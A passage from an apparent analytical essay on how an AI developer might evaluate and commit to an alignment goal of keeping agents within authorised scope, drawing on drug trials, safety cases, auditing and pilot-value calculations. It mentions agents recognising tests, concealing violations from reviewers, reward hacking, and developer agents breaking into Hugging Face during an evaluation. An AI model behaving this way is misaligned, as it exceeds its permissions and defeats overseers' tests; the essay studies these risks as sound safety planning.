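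In an outside comparison, *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) calculated that 13.2% of the drugs AstraZeneca tested between 2006 and 2022 won a first American approval, against an average of 14.3% for 18 large companies. The comparison doesn't refute the company's figures, because it includes the bad years and uses a different measure, but it gives no sign that AstraZeneca did better than its rivals overall.

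Target validation is still worth copying, because a developer can often check quickly whether its method addresses the cause of a problem. Suppose a developer wants to reduce an agent's violations from 10 to 1 in every 10,000 tasks by training it to ask whenever a permission is unclear. Before training, a few reviewers could sort 200 past violations by cause in a week. If the permission was unclear in only 40 of them, even a perfect version of the method would prevent only 20% of violations. The agent would still commit 8 in every 10,000 tasks, so the developer would need another method to reach its goal.

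### Readiness levels

Even if a method addresses the right cause, it may be too immature to build a plan on. NASA rates a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. The table shows five of these technology readiness levels, each with an invented equivalent for a method that keeps agents within their authority.

| Level | What engineers have shown in space technology | What a developer might have shown |
|---|---|---|
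| 3 | The basic idea works in an experiment | The method reduces violations in a toy task |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | It works on a small model doing simple office tasks |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | It works on a current commercial model with realistic tasks and access |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | It works in a limited trial with real customers |
| 9 | The finished system has flown successful missions | Customers have used the finished agent for a long time, and reviewers have confirmed its violation rate |

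The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has spent decades comparing the maturity of technologies with the results of the programmes that use them. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) rated 23 technologies on the scale and found that the ratings matched how products using those technologies later turned out. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 weapon systems, only 16% of which had fully mature technologies when development began. Costs rose by about 32% in programmes that began with immature technologies, compared with about 3% in those that began with mature ones.

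These programmes also differed in other ways. A military that wants a revolutionary aircraft has to use newer technology than one that wants a better truck, and the aircraft might run over budget for other reasons. In a later report on similar practices, GAO describes the relationship as a correlation. But a causal link is plausible, because if engineers design a whole aircraft around an engine that doesn't exist yet, and the engine turns out heavier than they expected, they have to redesign much of the aircraft.

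The Pentagon has often ignored this advice. According to Air Force Times, GAO found in 2026 that 18 of 40 programmes had entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies. A readiness scale therefore makes little difference unless somebody can refuse to start a programme that scores too low.

Developers could use such a scale to avoid promising customers something that has only worked in an experiment. One training method devised by AI agents did well on small models but produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, so it would be at about level 4. A bank told only that "the method works" might assume it was at level 7.

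The scale works less well when the system keeps changing. A heat shield that survived re-entry will probably survive the next one, but a training method that reached level 7 on one model may be back at level 4 on a more capable one, because the new model can do things the old one couldn't. Any rating of an alignment method should therefore name the model, the tasks and the access the agent had.

### Correcting a forecast with past projects

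Project planners usually forecast a project's cost by adding up its parts. They tend to leave out problems they haven't thought of, and some deliberately understate the cost to win approval. Reference-class forecasting starts instead with what happened to similar projects. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first use in project management, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

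A planner first chooses a class of similar past projects, then works out how far they exceeded their estimates, and then decides where the new project belongs in that range. According to a briefing on the Edinburgh trams by the consultancy Oxford Global Project, the class should normally contain at least 10 projects. In 2004, guidance for Britain's Department for Transport gave the following increases, or "uplifts", to a project's estimated cost.

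| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Planners put the basic cost of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 at £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies, which makes £319 million. The rail uplifts give:

- 50% chance: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
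- 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The planners' contingency was only 25% of the basic cost, so going by past rail projects, they were more likely than not to exceed their budget.

An uplift shows how much money to set aside, but it doesn't ensure that the project is managed well. Edinburgh opened a shorter tram line than planned, three years late, for £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* notes that the company in charge had a risk policy and advisers to help it manage risk.

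Researchers still disagree about how much reference-class forecasting improves accuracy. It is best suited to correcting honest optimism, because a planner who wants to mislead a funder can argue that the project belongs in a more favourable class, or that it is too unusual to compare with anything.

A developer can apply the same correction to a deadline. At the end of October 2026, it has 26 months left to meet the authorised-scope goal. If it looks up ten of its earlier projects to cut an error rate and finds that they typically took 50% longer than planned, a 26-month plan would probably take 39 months and finish in January 2030. To finish by the end of 2028, the developer needs a plan scheduled to take about 17 months. The ten projects should include any that it abandoned, since otherwise the sample will contain only those that went well enough to finish.

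### Stage gates and criteria written in advance

An organisation can release resources one stage at a time and decide after each stage whether to continue.

The first phase of a drug trial mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third tests it on many more patients. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 835 companies in which 64% of drugs passed the first phase, 32% of those passed the second, and 60% of those passed the third. Of every 100 drugs that entered the first phase, only about 20 reached the third, which is usually the most expensive. Screening out the rest early can save a great deal of money, even though it doesn't make any drug more effective.

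Developers have begun to use gates too. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it is less certain that the model is aligned.

When a project must pass a review before it continues, the criteria matter as much as the review itself. Before a large clinical trial, researchers often run a smaller pilot to test whether the full trial is practical, and "progression criteria" determine what happens next. *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot* (2019), an audit of publicly funded trials, explains that researchers set these criteria with the funder before the trial starts. Many of the criteria use traffic-light colours, with amber for problems that may be fixable.

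*Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* describes a trial of ways to give steroids to people who suddenly lose their hearing. The researchers expected to recruit 81 people in nine months and set these thresholds:

| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, compared with the plan | At least 100% | 70–99% | Below 70% |
| Patients who receive the treatment assigned to them | At least 90% | 70–89% | Below 70% |
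| Patients who drop out | Below 5% | 5–10% | Above 10% |

The trial continues unchanged only if all three measures are green. An amber result leads to a review of possible changes, while a red one leads to a discussion with the funder about whether the trial should continue.

A developer could write similar criteria for agent D in the earlier forecast, which it plans to release in October 2027. The previous agent committed 10 violations in 10,000 test tasks. Reducing that number to 1 in two steps, by the same factor each time, would require agent D to commit about 3.2.

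| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 10,000 tasks | 0–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
| Tasks completed, compared with what an unrestricted agent could complete within its permission | At least 95% | 85–94% | Below 85% |
| Share of tests that the agent recognises | Below 20% | 20–60% | Above 60% |

Even with 10,000 tasks, chance affects the result. An agent exactly on track would get a green result for violations 60% of the time, amber 35% and red 5%. An agent no better than its predecessor would get green only 1% of the time and red 87%. The criteria are good at identifying a stalled project, but one green or amber result doesn't show precisely how well a project is going. Deciding whether a pilot is worth its cost requires a separate calculation.

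*Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* (2023) advises researchers to justify each threshold and to treat the criteria as guidelines rather than strict rules. That flexibility is sensible for a hearing-loss trial, where slow recruitment may just mean the researchers need more hospitals. It is riskier when the people running a project also judge it, because they can nearly always find a reason why a red result doesn't count. A developer could keep some flexibility by requiring written approval from someone outside the team for any exception to a red result.

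Most published work on progression criteria is about how to write them, and there is little evidence on whether trials that use them turn out better. The main advantage of progression criteria for alignment research is that they prevent people from choosing the standard after seeing the result.

### Safety cases before operation

Passing a gate shows that a project met certain thresholds, but those thresholds may not be enough to ensure safety. Hazardous industries therefore often require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

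In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began to require offshore operators to submit a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before they could operate. The operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions are enough, so following a general list of rules isn't sufficient.

A safety case for payment agents might claim that they will lose a bank no more than £1 million a year. The argument could rest on three smaller claims: the agents rarely exceed their authority, the payment system blocks transfers above £10,000, and reviewers find most improper transfers within a day. Each claim needs its own evidence. Writing the argument out also exposes gaps, such as the fact that the £10,000 limit does little to limit total losses if an agent can make a thousand transfers before a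 reviewer looks.

It is hard to measure how much safety cases reduce accidents, because regulators usually introduce them across a whole industry and alongside other reforms, but easier to show that a bad one can do harm. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people who prepared it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

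In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new complexity.

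A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the proposed procedure. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment of the model and monitoring are good enough. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a written dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

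The written dissent addresses the main weakness of the Nimrod case, since it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. But the people who can veto a run are senior leaders of the company that wants to train the model. Oversight bodies and auditors could inspect the case, but their approval wouldn't be required. An oil company, by contrast, needs the regulator to accept its safety case. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out fully.

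The timing also differs. A platform's safety case comes before operation, when nobody is exposed to the danger. An AI model can cause harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. That is a good reason to require a safety case before a run continues, even though developers know less about the model then than they will later.

### Independent review and the problem of hindsight

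Independent reviewers can be less independent than they look. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a randomised experiment. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

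This is stronger evidence than most comparisons in other fields, because the factories that got the new system were randomly chosen. It suggests that a developer should not choose its own auditors, or at least should not be able to drop them for reporting an unwelcome result. But measuring smoke is fairly simple, and honest auditors can still miss a flaw in an AI model if they lack good tests.

Reviewers also have to check what people tell them. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), investors sued over bonds issued by a company that built bowling alleys. The banks that sold the bonds had asked the company's managers sensible questions but accepted the answers without looking at its contracts and other records. The court ruled that this was not a reasonable investigation. Similarly, auditors who only interview a developer's staff have not done due diligence on its model. They need access to the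 model, the training records and the results of failed tests, and the developer has to disclose problems that the auditors wouldn't know to ask about.

After a failure, courts try to judge whether the original decision was careless by what people knew or could have found out at the time. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, well above the market price. They had decided in about two hours, after a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable because they hadn't informed themselves properly, even though the price may have been a good one.

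Judging a decision fairly is difficult once the outcome is known. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but more than half of the second group thought the city had been negligent.

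If the authorised-scope project fails, a dated record can show whether the developer had good reasons to try or ignored a warning. If the project succeeds, the record can show that the developer was lucky, which matters if it plans to make the next commitment in the same way.

### Where the comparisons fail

Minikel and colleagues studied nearly 30,000 combinations of target and disease, but companies have publicly adopted only a few alignment goals with deadlines, and these differ greatly. A developer can use related projects instead, such as its own attempts to make software more reliable, but it then has to guess how similar they are to the alignment goal. Because it chooses which projects to compare, it can easily find a class of them that supports what it already wanted to do.

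People in other fields also agree more about what counts as success. A regulator either approves a drug or doesn't, and anyone can compare the cost of a tram line with its budget. In alignment, one researcher may count a reduction in hallucination as progress while another considers it a step towards a more dangerous system. Without an agreed measure, people couldn't calculate a success rate even with hundreds of past cases.

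An AI model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may detect that it is being tested. Engineers have met a simpler form of this problem. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Europe later added tests on public roads. Somebody at the company had written that software, and investigators could look for it in the code. But an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet reliably find it by reading the model's parameters.

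Drug companies compete fiercely, but none can sell a new drug without approval, so a careful company knows that its rivals face similar tests. AI developers don't have that assurance. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

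Developers can reduce this pressure by agreeing on common requirements. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. He also suggests that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of 2026 unless a competitor catches up. The company would give up less under this conditional promise than under an unconditional one, but the promise would lapse as soon as a less careful competitor caught up, which is when caution may matter most. Competition can be a reason to investigate faster, but it doesn't make an immature method more likely to work.

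### Questions to answer before committing

A team planning a short, easily reversed experiment can answer these questions in an afternoon, with a sentence for each. Someone outside the team should check the evidence for every answer before the team makes a public promise that other organisations will rely on.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What will count as success, for which system and by when? | A dated statement that two outside reviewers apply in the same way to the same sample cases |
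| What would happen if the project succeeded, or got only halfway? | Written objections from the people affected, with the developer's answers |
| Is the goal possible as stated? | A list of relevant impossibility theorems, showing which of their assumptions hold for this system |
| How well does current practice work? | The measured failure rate with existing safeguards |
| Does the method address the actual cause? | A sample of past failures, sorted by cause by people who did not develop the method |
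| Where has the method already worked? | A readiness level that names the model, the tasks and the access it had |
| How often would the tests miss a failure? | Blind trials with planted flaws, and an estimate of how often the model recognises a test |
| How did similar projects turn out? | The results of at least ten, including abandoned ones, or an admission that there are too few |
| What result would stop or change the project? | Thresholds with reasons, written before the pilot, and the name of the person who will apply them |
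| Why is it safe to begin the next stage? | A safety case, a written dissent and the team's response |
| Who checked the evidence? | A record of who chose and paid the reviewers, what they could inspect and where they disagreed |
| What will the developer do if a rival goes ahead first? | Written conditions under which it would wait, continue or stop |
| How could others judge the decision fairly later? | A dated file of what the decision-makers knew, what they assumed and which warnings they rejected |

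## Estimating the odds and deciding whether to commit

After a developer has checked a goal and found nothing that rules it out, someone still has to estimate the chance of success and decide what to do. The usual way to estimate this is to ask experts to read the plan. Several studies have tested how well experts predict research results.

### How well researchers predict results

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the written proposals from 1 to 10. The recruits then spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and other experts scored the finished work without knowing whether a human or the AI had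 proposed it.

| Source of the idea | Average overall score as a proposal | Average overall score when finished | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI system | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower once the projects were done, although the final difference could be chance. The correlations in the last column matter more to a funder. A correlation near 0 means that a proposal's score was almost no help in predicting how the project would turn out. But 43 projects are too few for a precise estimate. For the human ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

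The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Many reviewers of proposals assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. A funder can reduce this problem by asking reviewers to rate separately how good success would be and how likely it is.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied the easier question of which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs, on topics that included alignment. The majority was right about 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would give. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search for papers, was right about 29 (64.4%). On a larger set of 1,585 pairs it reached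 77%, while models without this training did no better than chance.

The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so a careful review might do better. Later models also seem to predict better without special training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), GPT-5 chose the better idea 61.1% of the time, and a much smaller model reached 77.1% after training on past results.

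Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of 269 ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes, but this share ranged from 94% on one task to 39% on another. All five models underestimated the largest effects.

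In these studies, an agreed score showed who was right. Alignment research often has no such score, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, Anthropic, 2026) measured how often experienced safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Estimated agreement was 53% before the researchers discussed the proposals, and 68% when they had discussed them and felt strongly. Even on 92 pairs selected for clear differences, it was only 77%, and the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have been wrong even when they agreed.

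Expert forecasts have some value. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that people's forecasts of study results have some predictive power but also systematic errors. So if a panel gives an alignment programme a 20% chance of success, the developer should check whether its decision would also make sense at 10% or 40%.

### Which safety research experts consider tractable

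O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The 53 who took part rated the areas they knew about. For "importance", they rated how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For "tractability", they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

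| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings. The first area in the table ranked highest overall, based on three or four opinions. They describe the results as directional. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, which could not be checked because the survey was anonymous.

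A tractability rating is not a probability of success either. Someone can be sure that $10 million would improve the monitoring of agents and still doubt that any agent will meet the authorised-scope goal by the end of 2028. The survey is more useful for finding work to try on a small scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which collects points of broad agreement among researchers, can also help with this, though researchers can agree that a problem deserves attention without expecting anyone to solve it.

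### Planning for several levels of difficulty

A developer that can't estimate the odds precisely can plan for several possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios and what the company would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses and help with problems such as misuse |
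| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic did not say how likely it considered each scenario, and its staff disagreed widely. A developer that uses this approach should add probabilities so it can see where its overall estimate comes from. Suppose it gives the three scenarios chances of 10%, 50% and 40%, and thinks its programme would have a 90%, 20% and 2.5% chance of success in them. The overall chance of success is 9% + 10% + 1% = 20%. Almost half of that comes from the first scenario, where the problem is easy and the programme may hardly be needed.

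The plan works only if the company can tell which scenario it is in. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful AI. The company would also have to announce that its business was too dangerous to continue, and the 2023 document does not specify what evidence would be enough to justify that announcement.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a US government takeover of the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She wants the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is. If deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) prove difficult to reduce, that is evidence that alignment is hard, whereas remedies that keep working as models grow suggest it is easier.

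She recommends a separate team for each line of research, because nobody knows which will work. Another team, independent of the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The leaders would keep the option of stopping. A board with legal authority could also refuse to let the project train a new model. This board may be the most important part of the proposal, because a government that starts such a project to beat its rivals will find it hard to stop voluntarily.

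### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a research programme costs 100, success would be worth 400, and the chance of success is 0.2. On average, committing to it is worth

0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20

Declining is worth 0, so the developer should decline. It would need a chance of at least 0.25 to break even.

Now suppose the developer can first run a pilot at a cost of 5. The pilot gives an encouraging result 80% of the time if the programme would succeed and 20% of the time (a false positive) if it would fail.

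Out of 100 such programmes, 20 would succeed and 80 would fail. The pilot encourages the developer in 16 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. An encouraging result therefore raises the chance of success to 16/32, or 0.5, and committing is then worth 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 100. After a discouraging result the chance is only 4/68, or about 6%, so the developer declines. Encouraging results come 32% of the time, so the whole strategy is worth

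0.32 × 100 − 5 = 27

The value of information is 32, and the developer pays 5 for it. A perfect pilot would let the developer commit only to programmes that succeed, which would be worth 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the developer should pay at most 60 for any test before this decision.

With 60% false positives, the pilot is worthless. It encourages the developer in 16 of the 20 good programmes and 48 of the 80 bad ones, so an encouraging result raises the chance that the programme is good only to 16/64, or 0.25. At that chance, committing gains the developer nothing on average, so the 5 spent on the pilot is lost. If the false-positive rate is f, the strategy is worth 43 − 80f, so the pilot is worth running only if f is below about 54%.

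Making a pilot larger doesn't always make it more accurate. Suppose the developer tries a new training method on agent C from the earlier example, which commits 10 violations in 10,000 tasks, and counts five or fewer violations as encouraging. A method that reduces the rate to 3.2, which would put the developer on track for its goal, passes about 90% of the time, while a method that changes nothing passes 7% of the time.

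But some methods work on agent C and then fail on the agent of 2028, much as one method did well on small models and produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. If 15% of the programmes that will eventually fail begin with such a method, the false-positive rate is about 19%, and if half do, it is about 48%. Testing on more tasks would remove the errors due to chance, but these methods would still pass.

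The calculation also shows how much the uncertainty about the odds matters. The following figures assume the original pilot.

| Chance of success | Value of committing at once | Value of piloting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −60 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −20 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 131 |

Piloting is the best choice when the chance of success is between about 10% and 54%. Two experts who estimate the chance at 15% and 45% can therefore agree to run the pilot without resolving their disagreement.

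There is some direct evidence that pilots improve decisions. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an AI research agent had 24 hours for each of 20 machine-learning tasks and repeatedly had to choose which of several candidate programs to run in full.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model judged the candidates | 0.711 |
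| A language model judged them after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| The agent ran every candidate and kept the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

Judgement alone closed 42% of the gap between random choice and the best available choice, and judgement with pilots closed 70%. The pilots slowed progress early on but led to better results by the end. However, these choices took hours and were scored automatically, so pilots may help less with an alignment goal that takes years.

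AI may also make pilots cheaper. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same research problems and asked them to design experiments, which another AI carried out. They estimate that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. But the researchers chose the problems, and picked ones with quick feedback, so the result is little evidence of whether an AI would choose a good alignment goal.

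### When failure looks like success

A failed programme wastes its budget, but it can do much more damage if the developer wrongly believes it succeeded, because a bank may then dismiss the staff who check its AI agents' payments.

Suppose the final audit wrongly passes 30% of failed programmes, and each of these mistakes does harm worth 300. Committing at once is then worth

−20 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 300 = −92

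With the pilot, the developer goes ahead with a programme that will fail only 16% of the time. This reduces the expected harm to 0.16 × 0.3 × 300 = 14.4, so the strategy is worth 12.6. If the harm from each mistake were more than about 560, the developer should decline even with the pilot available.

These figures hold only if the pilot's errors are independent of the audit's. If both miss violations because the agent recognises when it is being tested, every failed programme that passes the pilot might also pass the audit. The expected harm would then be 0.16 × 300 = 48, and the strategy would be worth −21. The developer may therefore gain more from a different kind of audit than from a larger pilot.

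### Committing, piloting, spreading effort or declining

Suppose the developer has four possible goals, each with the same costs and odds as before, and can afford only one full programme. It could pilot all four for 20 and commit to one whose pilot gave an encouraging result. If the goals' prospects are unrelated, there is a 79% chance that at least one pilot will be encouraging.

| Option | Value if failure costs only the budget | Value if a false success also does harm of 300 |
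|---|---|---|
| Commit to one goal at once | −20 | −92 |
| Pilot one goal, and commit if the result is encouraging | 27 | 13 |
| Pilot four goals, and commit to one with an encouraging result | 59 | 23 |
| Decline all four | 0 | 0 |

Spreading effort works here because the goals can fail separately. If all four depend on reviewers being able to read an agent's reasoning, their pilots may succeed or fail together. The developer would then learn no more from four pilots than from one, and the strategy would be worth only 32 − 20 = 12. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate teams are useful for the same reason, as long as they don't all rely on the same assumption.

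Dividing the full budget among goals is different from running several pilots. If the developer spends 25 on each goal and each goal's chance of success falls in proportion, to 5%, the average result is still −20. The result is worse if a quarter of a team can't do the work at all. It usually makes more sense to spread the cheap early work across several goals and concentrate the expensive later work.

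Declining is worth 0 only if the developer would otherwise spend the 100 on something worth 100. If other safety work would return 130, declining is worth 30. Running a pilot first is still better, because the developer can switch to the other work if the result is discouraging. That strategy is worth 0.32 × 100 + 0.68 × 30 − 5, or about 47. Declining without a pilot is better only if the other work would return more than about 184. A developer that declines a goal can also adopt an easier one, such as agents that ask for approval before every payment.

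### Momentum, delay and rivals

Making a commitment can improve the odds of success. In an earlier example, a developer had a 50% chance of persisting and a 60% chance of success if it did, so its overall chance was 30%. If a public promise raised the chance of persisting to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 54%.

Committing at once can raise the chance of success, but this is a weaker reason to skip the pilot than it seems. Suppose it raises the chance in the main example from 0.2 to 0.3. Committing at once is then worth 20, which is still less than the 27 from piloting first. The chance would have to reach about 0.32 before committing at once was better. The developer can often get the benefits of both by running the pilot quietly and making the promise afterwards, unless the programme needs people who won't join until the commitment is firm. A promise can help a team get through a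 difficult year, but it can also keep the team working after it should have stopped.

Pilots take time, and delay can make success less valuable. If waiting six months reduces the value of success from 400 to 340, the value of piloting falls from 27 to about 17. Delay matters more when the odds are already good. With a 40% chance of success, the developer should skip the pilot if waiting would reduce the value of success by more than about 15%. The developer can limit the delay by recruiting staff and preparing data during the pilot, since both would be useful for other projects.

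Rivals complicate the comparison because they may go ahead whatever the developer does. Suppose a rival's unreliable agents will do harm worth 30 unless the developer succeeds and customers choose its agents instead. The harm happens whether the developer declines or tries and fails, so the only change to the calculation is that success is worth 430 instead of 400. Committing at once is then worth 0.2 × 430 − 100 = −14 compared with declining. That is better than the −20 without the rival, but declining is still the better choice. Committing would break even only if success prevented harm of at least 100.

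"Someone else will build it anyway" is a good argument only to the extent that the developer's success would change what happens. The developer should also consider whether its announcement would lead a rival to hurry and test less, which could cancel the benefit.

### Do large projects need a detailed roadmap?

The odds estimate depends partly on how much of the plan exists. In an online exchange about Google DeepMind's work on AI safety, a critic argued that a large, important project should have a roadmap, because people can check a detailed plan for consistency and see where it is likely to fail. The critic saw only a vague intention to work out the plan as data came in and to have AI do much of the alignment research.

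Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the company, disagreed. In his experience, detailed roadmaps suit moderate projects of up to about 10 person-years, but not large and complex ones. He added that startups, which also do something new, aren't usually advised to write them. He also doubted that more detail would persuade anyone. The company had already published a paper of more than 100 pages on risks and remedies, and he thought hardly anyone outside the company cared whether the paper was consistent or likely to work.

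The critic offered to bet, at odds of at least 10 to 1, that projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had early roadmaps, but admitted not having checked. By "roadmap" the critic meant a list of the core technical problems with plausible solutions to try, even if the project later discarded all of them. Shah replied that the company's paper met this standard. The critic still doubted the paper dealt with superintelligence, and thought a company without a plan for superintelligence should say so publicly and to its own leaders.

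Each side has some historical support. President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, but NASA didn't choose its method until the following year. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of producing bomb material at once, and in 1944 it abandoned its first design for a plutonium bomb after measurements showed it wouldn't work. The people running both projects knew early which problems they had to solve, and they changed important parts of their plans. But both projects are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often projects with similar plans fail.

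Before making a large commitment, a developer should probably require a list of core problems, even if it doesn't require a detailed schedule. For the authorised-scope goal, the list would include unclear permissions, agents that recognise tests, and violations that reviewers miss. Each problem needs at least one candidate solution and a way to test it. If a problem has no candidate solution, the developer is relying on a future invention and should lower its estimate of the odds. The developer can also use the list to pick the problem most likely to make the project fail, and pilot that first.

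### Writing stop criteria

Once a programme is under way, the money already spent no longer matters to the decision to continue. If success is worth 400 and finishing costs another 60, the developer breaks even with a 15% chance of success, even if it required at least 25% to start. Near the end, so little is left to spend that almost any programme can look worth finishing. The possibility of a false success changes this, as the following figures show for the same audit, which wrongly passes 30% of failures.

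| Money still to spend | Minimum chance if failure costs only money | Minimum chance if a false success does harm of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 39% |
| 60 | 15% | 31% |
| 20 | 5% | 22% |

Nobody can observe the chance of success directly, so the developer has to translate these minimums into observable results. "We will stop if progress is disappointing" doesn't do this, because the team can always describe its progress as promising. A usable criterion for the authorised-scope goal could be:

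> If agent D commits seven or more violations in the 10,000 test tasks of October 2027, the developer will withdraw its 2028 deadline within 30 days and inform every customer. The outside reviewers count the violations. A board member who does not run the programme applies this rule, and can make an exception only by sending customers written reasons.

The developer also needs criteria for other ways in which the programme could go wrong.

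| When | Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent C still commits more than five violations in 10,000 tasks with the new training method | It drops the method and pilots another |
| At any time | Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted violations | It stops counting test results as progress until it has a better test |
| At any time | An agent conceals a violation from reviewers | It suspends customers' use of the agent and asks outsiders to investigate |
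| August 2028 | The agent due for release in October commits seven or more violations in 30,000 tasks | It gives up the 2028 deadline and sells the agent only with human review |

The thresholds should reflect how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An agent that exactly meets the goal of 1 violation in 10,000 tasks would trigger the last criterion about 3% of the time, while one with three times that rate would trigger it 79% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more agents that miss the goal but also stop more that meet it.

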